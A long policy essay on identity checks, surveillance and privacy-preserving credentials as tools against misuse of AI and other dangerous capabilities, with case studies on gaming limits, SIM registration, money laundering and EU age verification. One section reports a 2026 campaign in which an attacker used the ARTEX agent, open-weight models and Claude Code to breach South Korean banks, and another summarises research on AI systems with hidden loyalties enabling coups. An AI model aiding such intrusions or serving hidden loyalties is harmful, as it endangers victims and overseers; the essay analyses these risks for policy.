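A society can rely on records to catch people who forge banknotes or write insulting comments, because it can survive the offences that happen before the arrest. It may not survive the first release of a pathogen that could kill billions, so an arrest afterwards may be too late.

Whether a record deters someone depends partly on what they have to lose, even when the harm is small. A record of misconduct usually threatens a professional with a licence, a salary and a reputation, but a recruit who legally buys a few boxes of cold medicine and sells them for cash doesn't worry much about a pharmacy log.

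This suggests that the AI companies' programmes for verified hackers could deter some of their members from misuse. An accredited tester who attacks a company without permission could lose their career, and the logs would show which account did it. That may deter a dishonest employee at an honest firm, whom the application process can't easily detect. The logs would do little to deter a criminal who has bought access to someone else's account, or an attacker in a country that won't extradite.

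The companies could test whether their records deter anyone, and at less expense than most governments. Like the authorities in Los Angeles, a company could remind a random half of its users that it keeps a traceable record, then compare how often each half breaks the rules. This would measure the effect on ordinary misuse, which is common enough to count, but would reveal almost nothing about the very rare user who wants to cause a catastrophe.

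## Can identity rules be enforced once the power can be copied?

A record can deter people only if somebody makes it, which requires a moment when users have to show who they are. A pharmacy can log its customers because the medicine is behind the counter. Someone who already has a copy of an AI model on a home computer never comes to a counter. Critics of identity rules conclude that they can't replace a technical limit:

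1. An identity rule needs a place where somebody can apply it.
2. That place works only if a technical or physical barrier stops people from going around it.
3. A learned skill or a downloaded file has no such place.
4. The rule therefore fails where the technical limit is missing, which is exactly where a society needs a substitute.

### How well the argument holds

An identity rule needs either a chokepoint or a great deal of watching. Driving licences work without a chokepoint. A car starts for anybody, and roads don't have gates that check licences, but people drive in public, usually many times a year, so the police can stop some of them and ask. They can't do this with someone who runs a model once in a spare room. To check people there, a government would need inspectors or sensors wherever people have computers, which would turn the identity rule into mass surveillance.

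The claim that identity checks need a barrier is harder to dispute. A check works only if people can't easily get what they want without it. The barrier doesn't have to be strong, since few people would burgle a pharmacy for cold medicine, but the check can't stop anyone who is able and willing to get past the barrier. South Korea's real-name law depended on websites that could refuse to publish a comment, and it couldn't control people who moved to foreign sites.

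The weakest step is the claim about skills and files, because people usually need something else to do harm with them. Someone who knows how to grow a dangerous virus still needs a sample or a piece of DNA. Someone who downloads a large AI model needs chips to run it, and a thief who steals bank data has to find a buyer and then move the money. Each of these steps may have its own chokepoint. This reply works best when the missing ingredient is scarce or unusual, like a virus sample. It doesn't help with easy nukes, and it helps only a little with hacking, because a hacker who rents a few chips looks much like any other customer.

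Supporters of identity rules also reply that most people take the easiest route. A hosted model needs no installation and is usually better than the free alternative. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model for hacking, 900 of them use a hosted service, and the service catches 80 per cent of those. It stops 720 people, even though all of them could have downloaded another model.

That would be a great success against ordinary crime, but not against a weapon if each person who goes elsewhere could use it to destroy a city. The proportions also depend on how strict the rule is, because tighter checks give the people with the most to hide the most reason to leave.

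Games, phones and bank accounts all have a chokepoint, so identity rules should work better for them than for a copied file. The results in those cases are therefore a rough upper limit on how well identity rules could work for the file.

### Children's gaming in China

In November 2019 the Chinese government told game companies to register players under their real names and to limit minors to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Companies could enforce the limit through their servers, which can end a player's session.

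David Zendle, Catherine Flick, Elena Gordon-Petrovskaya and colleagues tested the effect of China's playtime rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). They analysed more than seven billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion player profiles in China, with data from Unity, a company whose software many game makers use. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the rule began, a profile was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance that a change that small wouldn't matter in practice, so they concluded that heavy play had neither fallen nor risen in a meaningful way.

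The study couldn't separate children from adults. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players, even perfect enforcement would have reduced the total by only a tenth, and other changes could easily have hidden that. The study also covered only the first weeks of the rule, before the government had a national system for checking players' identities. It is good evidence that the rule didn't greatly change gaming in China overall, but weak evidence about its effect on children.

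In September 2021, the Chinese government tightened the rule to let minors play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time people spent on its games in China that month, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier.

Tencent's figure depends on the age attached to each account, so a child who plays on a grandparent's account counts as an adult. Surveys suggest that this matters, because roughly a quarter of children may have been exceeding the limit of three hours a week. In 2022 a report by China's game industry association found that more than 75 per cent of minors played for less than that, while the market research firm Niko Partners found that 29 per cent of young players still played for more. Tencent had already started asking people on some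 adult accounts for a face scan at night, because a name given at registration doesn't show who is playing.

So the later rule probably reduced many children's playing time. Children are also about the easiest group to control, since they depend on adults for phones and money. And a government that wanted less gaming could accept 70 per cent compliance.

### Phone numbers in Hong Kong and Mexico

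Hong Kong began registering buyers of new prepaid SIM cards in March 2022 and disconnected older cards whose owners hadn't registered by late February 2023. One purpose was to make phone fraud easier to investigate. Police recorded 19,249 cases of deception in 2021, before the rule, and 44,480 in 2024, when it covered every active card.

Fraud was rising in many other places too, and much of it happened on websites and messaging apps, so registration may have prevented some cases without reversing the trend. But it could do little, because a caller abroad doesn't need a Hong Kong card and one person may register up to ten prepaid cards with each phone company. The network can't tell whether that person still has them. Some cards are registered with false details or with the real details of somebody who has sold or lent the card.

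Mexico's experience was worse. From 2009 the government required phone companies to register mobile users, because kidnappers and extortionists relied on phones that the police couldn't trace. Many people gave false details, and some registered in the name of President Felipe Calderón. The GSMA, which represents phone companies, later reported that daily extortion calls rose by 40 per cent and kidnappings by 8 per cent between 2009 and 2010. Mexico dropped the register within three years, after a review found that it hadn't helped to prevent or prosecute these crimes.

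The GSMA wrote in 2016 that it knew of no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the governments that favour registration haven't produced strong evidence to the contrary. In 2022 Mexico's Supreme Court struck down the country's second register, which would have included biometric data such as fingerprints. A third, which links each number to an official identity document, began in January 2026.

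Phone networks are about as good a place to enforce identity rules as a government could hope for, since every call passes through one. But the network identifies the SIM card, while the police need to know who is using it. An identity check at the time of sale becomes less informative each time the card changes hands. The same is true of an AI account, which is why Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has so many rules about logins.

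### Bank customers

Banks have checked their customers for decades and can freeze an account in the middle of a crime. They also risk large fines if they don't look for suspicious payments. If know-your-customer checks could stop determined criminals anywhere, they would probably do so in banking.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2 per cent of the money that passed through the financial system:

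$1.6 trillion × 0.2% = $3.2 billion

Europol, the European Union's police agency, reached a somewhat higher figure in *Does crime still pay?* (2016), estimating that European authorities had provisionally frozen 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, put the effect of the whole system on criminal finances at less than 0.1 per cent.

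These estimates are less precise than they look, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also measure the money that the authorities seized, not the crime that the checks prevented. A drug dealer who has to pay a launderer makes less profit, and somebody who expects the bank to ask questions may never try, but the seizure figures don't include either effect. A bank record can also help the police convict someone even if the money has gone.

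But the figures do rule out the idea that banks stop most criminal money. Criminals can use companies that hide the real owner, or people with genuine documents who move money for somebody else, so a bank may identify its customer correctly and still not know whose money it is handling. That matters because the argument about later chokepoints relies on bank checks to catch thieves the AI company missed. Bank checks also do nothing against an attacker who wants destruction rather than money.

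### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September 2026, an attacker using several AI tools, some free and some commercial, began attacking South Korean financial firms and took data from several of them within days. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. By late October, regulators had confirmed hacks at 16 financial companies that exposed roughly 100,000 people's information, according to Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*.

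The American security firm CrowdStrike linked the attacks it studied to a single internet address, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The server at that address was running ARTEX, an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and tries to exploit them. A Chinese engineer had put ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier in the year, with a notice against using it on real websites. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its user has to connect it to one.

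| Tool | What the attacker used it for | Where an identity check could apply |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, free software | Finding weaknesses and breaking in | At the first download, but not when somebody passes on a copy |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model | Running ARTEX | Only if the attacker used a hosted version |
| GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | Extra sessions in Claude Code | Only if the attacker used a hosted version |
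| Grok 4.6, a commercial model | Extra sessions in Claude Code | At the provider's account |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Writing a CV and looking for places to sell the data | At Anthropic's account, if Claude answered |

The last row includes "if" because Claude Code can work with other companies' models, as it did here with GLM-5.3 and Grok. CrowdStrike says the attacker asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that trade in Korean data. There is no public count of the requests that reached Anthropic's own models.

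The attacker seems to have been a beginner. When Moon asked what AI had enabled this person to do, Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team, answered "All of it." Finding flaws in websites and tricking the databases behind them used to take specialist knowledge. But Meyers also blamed the banks. The attacker got in through poorly secured supporting systems for employees and loan brokers, not the central banking systems.

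Investigators got a possible name for the attacker through folders left open on the server to anyone who found the address. A document in one folder contained a second address, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held settings and records of past AI sessions. In one session, the user had asked for a CV for a security researcher and supplied an age, a university and a town in Guangdong province, in southern China.

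CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, but they may be false. The user first entered a birth date that would make them 19, then later gave their age as 26. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that a man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike has only "moderate confidence" in its broader conclusion that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In early October, South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. They had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which were used to hide the attacker's real location.

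Investigators were lucky to get this far, because a slightly more careful attacker would have closed the folders and left the police with addresses they couldn't trace to anyone. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports that the attackers remained unidentified in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial firms between 2024 and early October 2026. In the other two, the authorities could name a ransomware group.

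### What a register would have changed

If every company that hosts an AI model had kept a verified register of its users, the police could have asked Grok's and Claude's providers for the name behind any account the attacker had and compared it with the CV. They might have had a solid lead within days. The case also gives some support to the view that people choose the easiest option, since this attacker had capable open-weight models and still used at least one commercial one.

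The register probably wouldn't have prevented the attacks. ARTEX works with many models, so a user who expects one company to ask for a passport can switch to another company's model or one on a private machine. The break-ins ran mainly on DeepSeek's model, whose files anyone can download. The commercial tools seem to have played a smaller part, and the attacker could have done without them.

The name in the register might also have been wrong. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so if the attacker used it there, they must already have hidden their location or got access through somebody else. An extra form would have been another such obstacle. It might have discouraged a beginner, but there is a market in borrowed and resold accounts for people who can't pass the checks.

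Even a correct name may not lead to an arrest. China already requires people to register phone numbers and internet accounts under their real names, so a suspect who lives there is probably in several registers. South Korean police can't search those registers without China's help, and Chinese law doesn't allow the government to extradite its own citizens. China could choose to prosecute the suspect itself. When reporters asked in October, its foreign ministry said it wasn't familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

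Better security on the banks' supporting systems would have worked against this attacker even if no one knew the attacker's name or country. Lee reports that the chair of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The commission was considering looser rules on separating banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use outside AI services to find their own weaknesses.

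### Rules that stop at the border

A government can quickly control a hosted model in its own country, as the US did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The company couldn't apply the identity rule at short notice, so it had to enforce the rule through its technical control of the models.

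No such order would work on GLM-5.3. Its Chinese maker, Zhipu, is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist that restricts what American companies can sell to it. The list didn't stop Zhipu from publishing a model that Americans can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China noted in a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models that a user can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also noted that NIST, the US standards agency, had rated a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking.

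The two committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. One of their main findings is that this use is widespread but hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Cursor's Composer 2 model, which was built on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, although its name doesn't indicate this.

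The report compares this with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. Congress eventually had to create a $5 billion programme to remove their products from American phone networks. Workers could at least find that equipment and take it away, whereas nobody can recall a model that has been copied onto thousands of computers.

In November the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites if they use Chinese models. It hadn't restricted the models themselves, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The House report goes further, with 12 recommendations that include an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

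These rules could work reasonably well on the companies they cover. Airbnb, for example, is easy to find and has lawyers and a reputation to protect. It has already replied that it relies "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. But the committees are mainly worried about dependence on China and hidden faults in the models. A register of companies that use Kimi would be useful to their customers but nearly useless for finding attackers, who won't publish a bill of materials.

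**Approval before release.** Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had already described a separate Senate draft with a similar power in September. The right time to act is before release, because the developer still controls the file. But Congress can't make a company in Beijing get approval before posting a file on a Chinese website. It could forbid American companies to use or distribute the file, but that would again affect mostly law-abiding users.

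**Rules for the sites that host models.** Some proposals in Washington would put pressure on distributors. Lawfare mentions liability for companies that host Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations, together with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Removing the files from popular American sites would make them harder to find and probably deter some casual misusers, but more determined people could get them from a foreign site or a friend.

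Just Security argues that export controls on American open-weight models would force developers to run know-your-customer checks, "destroying the core of open access", while misuse inside the United States would continue. Both points seem right. A developer who checks every recipient and forbids them to share the files no longer has an open model, and an export rule isn't aimed at Americans who misuse a model at home.

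Such a rule might also face a legal challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether US courts would treat a model's weights as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This approach would keep the models open and rely on what developers do before publication, such as filtering the training data.

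The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The legislation could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but it wouldn't make dangerous abilities scarcer, because an American open-weight model is as easy to copy as a Chinese one.

### Control before the copy exists

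Controls are most useful earlier, while a developer is still training the model or deciding whether to publish it. The House report notes that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. China, unlike the United States, can enforce such a rule on Chinese companies. If it did, the supply of new open-weight models would shrink considerably, though China would be acting for commercial or strategic reasons and not necessarily for safety. Developers in other countries could still publish their models, so control would require agreement among every country that can produce one. Few countries can do that now, far fewer than the number where people can run such a model.

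The United States can also restrict access to chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that train models in data centres abroad. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must check who their customers are, including who owns or controls them indirectly. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

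This is an identity rule with a strong barrier behind it, because advanced chips are hard to make and a developer needs thousands of them. Companies that hide their owners will make the rule harder to enforce, as they do with bank checks. But a data centre that trains a leading model is much harder to disguise than a bank transfer, so these checks have a better chance of working. If they work, they may delay the next Chinese model, but the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded will keep running.

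## What surveillance costs, and how far design can lower the cost

An identity rule collects information about everyone who obeys it, even if it fails to stop attackers. Somebody who sends a passport photo to a chatbot company, for example, takes a risk by doing so.

Besides costing money, surveillance has five main harms. Innocent people come under suspicion, others stop reading or saying things they have every right to, thieves steal the records, officials find new uses for them, and rulers may become impossible to remove. There is good evidence that the first four already happen. The fifth could be the worst but is the hardest to quantify.

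### Innocent people under suspicion

When attackers are rare, most alarms concern innocent people, and the harm depends largely on what happens next. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse and Google closed his account, The New York Times reported the following year. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still wouldn't restore the account. Software can recognise known illegal images fairly safely, but these photos were new, so Google had to judge what they showed without knowing about the nurse's request.

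Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shop's video of a thief. They held him for about 30 hours. The match was only a lead, but the police treated it as much stronger evidence. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone. That rule makes a false match less harmful even if the software never improves.

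### What people stop reading and saying

In June 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures made the NSA's internet surveillance front-page news. To look for self-censorship afterwards, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. His 2016 study, *Chilling Effects*, found that views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the method, and that views had been rising before the disclosures but declined over the following months. Reading these articles is legal, and voters have good reason to read them when judging a government's security policy.

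Page counts can't show why people stopped reading, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. But other evidence also suggests that awareness of surveillance makes people more cautious online. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in dozens of countries and found that, after the disclosures, searches for terms that might get people into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent, much less than page views had. In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitors the internet, then asked whether they would comment on a news story. The reminder made some people less willing to speak up when they thought others disagreed with them, especially those who considered the monitoring justified.

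Surveillance was far heavier in East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring areas where the Stasi had used more or fewer of them. Long after the regime fell, people in the more heavily watched areas trusted others less, voted less and earned less. The Stasi could also ruin careers and imprison people, so these results show the harm surveillance can do under a dictatorship, but the same harm may not follow from surveillance elsewhere.

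A law against police misuse would do little to ease people's fear of being judged by the public or by employers. Bostrom worries that people who believe everything is "on the record" will become bland and guarded, in case a remark attracts an angry crowd or spoils a job application.

### Stolen identity data

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had accessed its users' data through a company that handled customer support. The hackers may have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 people. Many had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age, so they disclosed a name, a face and a document number just to establish whether they were old enough.

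Discord continued with checks. *Online Age Assurance and Identity Checks* describes Discord's move towards mandatory age verification worldwide in early 2026, with help from Persona, which also processes IDs for OpenAI and Anthropic. Banks lose customer data too, as in the 2026 attacks in South Korea, though the 2011 theft from two Korean websites was far larger.

The risk grows with the number of places that keep a copy. Suppose 20 companies hold somebody's passport photo and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year:

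1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The 2 per cent is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how a risk that looks small to each company can be large for the customer. People can quickly change a stolen password, but not their face or date of birth.

### Uses nobody agreed to

Singapore's government promised that TraceTogether, its Covid-19 app, would use people's data only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited such requests to serious crimes. Many people would accept that exception, but the government had not told them about it when they installed the app.

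The NSA programme under Section 702 helped to find the New York subway plot, but officials have also misused it. The programme targets foreigners, but its database includes messages that Americans exchange with them. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of this data, including searches for protesters arrested in 2020 and donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI has since tightened its rules, but these searches show that the programme's successes against terrorism don't prove that officials use it only for its intended purpose.

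In early 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fell out over who could limit the military's use of Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said that it had no plans for either but that a supplier shouldn't decide what the military does within the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law hadn't kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and contacts without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life.

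In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and the early rulings were split between the two sides. OpenAI had meanwhile made its own agreement with the defence department, and later added wording against domestic surveillance.

The department had a reasonable point about democratic control, since nobody elected Anthropic. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the legislators who wrote the law assumed that nobody could afford to read everything. A company's refusal is also a fragile safeguard, because it works only while the government needs that company. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need anyone's permission.

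### Rulers nobody can remove

Bostrom accepts that better social control could help despots survive rebellions. And if the wrong group captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently. Bostrom also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who says that compulsory cameras in homes would be hard to dismantle, even if for many years officials had used them only with a warrant.

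Dictators have always depended on other people. In 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million East Germans, and any of them could refuse an order or do the job badly. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The report's main concerns are AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the strongest models.

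There is some evidence that AI already helps rulers stay in control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more face recognition after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But cameras don't make rule permanent, because they don't prevent leaders from dying, allies from turning on each other or economies from failing. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments have often softened after a change of leader, or because their people could see a better life abroad. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a worldwide totalitarian government arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand more, though he made this estimate long before AI could read a population's messages.

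### Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

A society may have to choose between a small chance of disaster without surveillance and a small chance of tyranny with it. On these two risks alone, a surveillance system is worth building if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × badness of catastrophe > rise in the chance of tyranny × badness of tyranny

All the percentages in this table are assumptions, chosen only to show how the comparison works.

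| Assumed chance over a century | No system | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Permanent tyranny | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |

The system with weak safeguards lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 2 points, so it is worth building only if tyranny is less than three-quarters as bad as the catastrophe. With strong safeguards, the system is slightly worse at stopping attackers, but it raises the chance of tyranny by only 0.3 points. It would be worth building even if tyranny were four times as bad as the catastrophe.

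How bad each outcome is depends partly on whether people could recover from it. If a pandemic killed 15 per cent of humanity, the survivors could rebuild, perhaps within a few generations. Nobody recovers from a permanent tyranny, so one that lasted for centuries could easily be worse than that pandemic. Extinction would change the comparison, since it is just as permanent and leaves nobody alive.

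The probabilities are even harder to settle. If the system with weak safeguards raised the chance of tyranny to 2 per cent instead of 3, it would be worth building even if tyranny were somewhat worse than the catastrophe, but nobody can measure such a small difference. The first column may also be too optimistic, given Bostrom's warning about systems built in a panic.

Ćirković argues that tyranny creates attackers, which would connect the two risks. He therefore recommends working on deradicalisation as well as resisting totalitarian movements. He hopes that people who turned against a cruel government still have moral instincts that others can appeal to, but he offers no evidence that such appeals work on would-be mass killers.

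These doubts are a reason to prefer measures that lower one risk without raising the other, such as repairing software or stockpiling masks. Where surveillance seems unavoidable, they are a reason to prefer systems that expire unless legislators renew them. The formula leaves out the other four costs, which people would bear even if neither disaster happened. Better design might reduce both those costs and the risk of tyranny.

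### Answering only the agreed question

A sniffer dog can tell the police that a bag contains explosives without showing them what else is inside. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain its aim, a system that enforces rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it.

Ordinary ways of sharing information make this difficult. Whoever receives a copy can do as they like with it. Useful facts also come bundled with others. For example, a driving licence that proves someone's age also shows their name and address. A supervisor who prevents abuse has to see the information as well, and so needs supervision too.

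Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts. The last column of the table shows how each part applies to a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

| Part | What it guarantees | In DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without reading it | The screening service can't read the customer's sequence |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the rest | "No match" doesn't reveal the customer's research |
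| Input verification | The information comes from where it should | The company proves it submitted the sequence it will make |
| Output verification | The processing followed the rules | An auditor confirms that the service used the agreed list |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Several bodies must approve a change to the list |

Much of this is possible with existing cryptography. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, already checks DNA orders in encrypted form. Some methods can in theory run any calculation on encrypted data, but they need either heavy computing or many messages between the parties. That is practical for a short genetic sequence but would be much harder for live video from every home.

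Bostrom suggests applying the idea to mass surveillance. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only what a particular decision required. He sees no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely it is to be achieved.

Such a design would leave thieves less to steal and make it harder for officials to reuse old data for a new purpose. It would mostly help people the system never flags. Once the system flags someone, an investigator usually has to look at the details, and the design would not have helped the father in San Francisco.

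Encryption also does not settle who decides what counts as suspicious. A system could search everyone's messages for people organising a strike, reveal only their names, and still satisfy all five guarantees. Trask and colleagues recognise this problem and ask of any ideal flow of information, "ideal for whom?" Their example is a company that uses its users' encrypted data to learn how to manipulate them, without seeing any individual's record.

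The problem is smaller when the question is precise. Biologists can argue about which sequences belong on a list, and an auditor can confirm that the service used the list. Whether a person is planning violence is a much vaguer question. OpenAI's staff could read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations and still disagreed about what to do. A government may also want to keep its criteria secret so that attackers can't avoid them, but then the public can't tell whether the criteria cover bomb-makers or striking workers.

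### Proving a fact without giving a name

An identity check usually collects far more information than it needs. An online alcohol seller has to know that a customer is an adult, and a forum's operators may want to know that each account belongs to a different person. Anonymous credentials, which cryptographers proposed in the 1980s, can prove such a fact without revealing anything else.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe one that proves its holder is a real person and not an AI. It depends on two things that AI systems can't do, which are turning up in the flesh and breaking strong cryptography. (Since December 2026 the second can't be taken for granted for every older algorithm.)

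An issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company, first checks that the applicant is a person to whom it hasn't already given a credential. It can do this with a passport, an eye or fingerprint scan, or recommendations from people it already trusts. The applicant's phone then creates two linked numbers, a secret key that only the applicant has and a public key that goes on the issuer's list of valid credentials. The issuer can record that a particular passport has been used without recording which key belongs to its holder, but it must also avoid storing details that could link the two, such as the exact time.

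When a forum later asks for proof, the phone shows that its secret key matches some key on the list, without revealing which. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without telling them anything more. The phone also calculates a pseudonym:

pseudonym = f(secret key, name of the service)

The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on a given website and a different one on every other site. Nobody can work out the credential from the pseudonym, so two websites can't compare pseudonyms to find the users they share. The issuer can't track its credentials across websites either, even if the websites cooperate with it.

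If someone breaks the rules, the forum can ban the pseudonym, and the person can't come back with the same credential. Cancelling a lost or stolen credential is harder, because an issuer that kept no link between people and keys doesn't know which key to remove. The issuer can instead give users back-up codes or make all credentials expire quickly. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers so that no single one has too much power. But somebody with credentials from five issuers could then open five accounts on a forum that accepts them all.

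Credentials can still exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could stop dissidents from getting a credential. Even a perfect proof does little for people who assume the government is listening. Adler and colleagues point out that people have to believe they are anonymous before they will speak freely.

### The EU's age-check app

The European Union is putting a simpler credential into practice. The European Commission has recommended that member states make age checks available by the end of 2026, and seven of them, including France, Italy and Spain, are testing the Commission's design this year.

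The European Commission's *Threat Model* explains how the design works. An approved issuer checks the user's age once, either through a national electronic ID or by reading a passport's chip and comparing the photo with the user's face. It then sends the user's phone a batch of about 30 signed proofs, each showing only that the holder is over 18. When a website asks for a proof, the user unlocks the app and approves the request. The website checks that the issuer is on an EU list but never contacts the issuer, which therefore doesn't learn what sites people visit.

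By default, nobody can cancel an individual proof. Proofs last three months at most, after which the user has to verify their age again. If criminals stole an issuer's signing key, their forgeries could work for up to three months, or until the EU removed that issuer from its list. The Commission accepts this because relatively little is at stake in an age check, and it advises adding a way to cancel proofs when the stakes are higher. They would surely be higher for access to an AI model that can break into networks.

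The design also can't verify that the person holding the phone is the one who passed the check. An adult could set up the app on a teenager's phone, and a business could pay adults to do this for strangers. Limits on how many batches one person can get would keep such a business small. Scanning the user's face every time would be more effective, but the Commission rejected that as too great an invasion of privacy for a yes-or-no question.

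EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has criticised the privacy of the EU's age-verification tool in detail. Its *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* quotes a version of the design in which zero-knowledge proofs were optional. Without them, each signed proof contains unique data, so an issuer that secretly kept copies could work with a website to find out who had visited it.

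The European Commission has since dealt with part of this complaint. Its *EU Age Verification Blueprint* says that a revision in August 2026 made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory, with the signed proofs as a fallback. People whose phones can't produce zero-knowledge proofs still have to trust the issuer to follow the rules, and websites have to accept the fallback. This could affect more than a few old phones if the software isn't ready, and in April Biometric Update reported that the iPhone version still lacked zero-knowledge proofs.

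EDRi's other objections are harder to fix with cryptography. The rules don't require issuers to keep permanent records, but EDRi wants the rules to forbid it. Some countries plan to ignore the Commission's specifications, and part of the code in Denmark's app is secret, so outsiders can't fully inspect it. Belgium and Austria are considering systems that would require people to give their legal identity before using social media or video-sharing sites. A government can also change what a credential reveals once everyone is used to showing it.

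### Anonymous users and traceable attackers

A credential is less useful to the police the better it protects its holder's privacy. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone harmed by an AI agent may want to sue its owner, and that a personhood credential alone won't identify the owner. It would show only that the agent acts for a real person.

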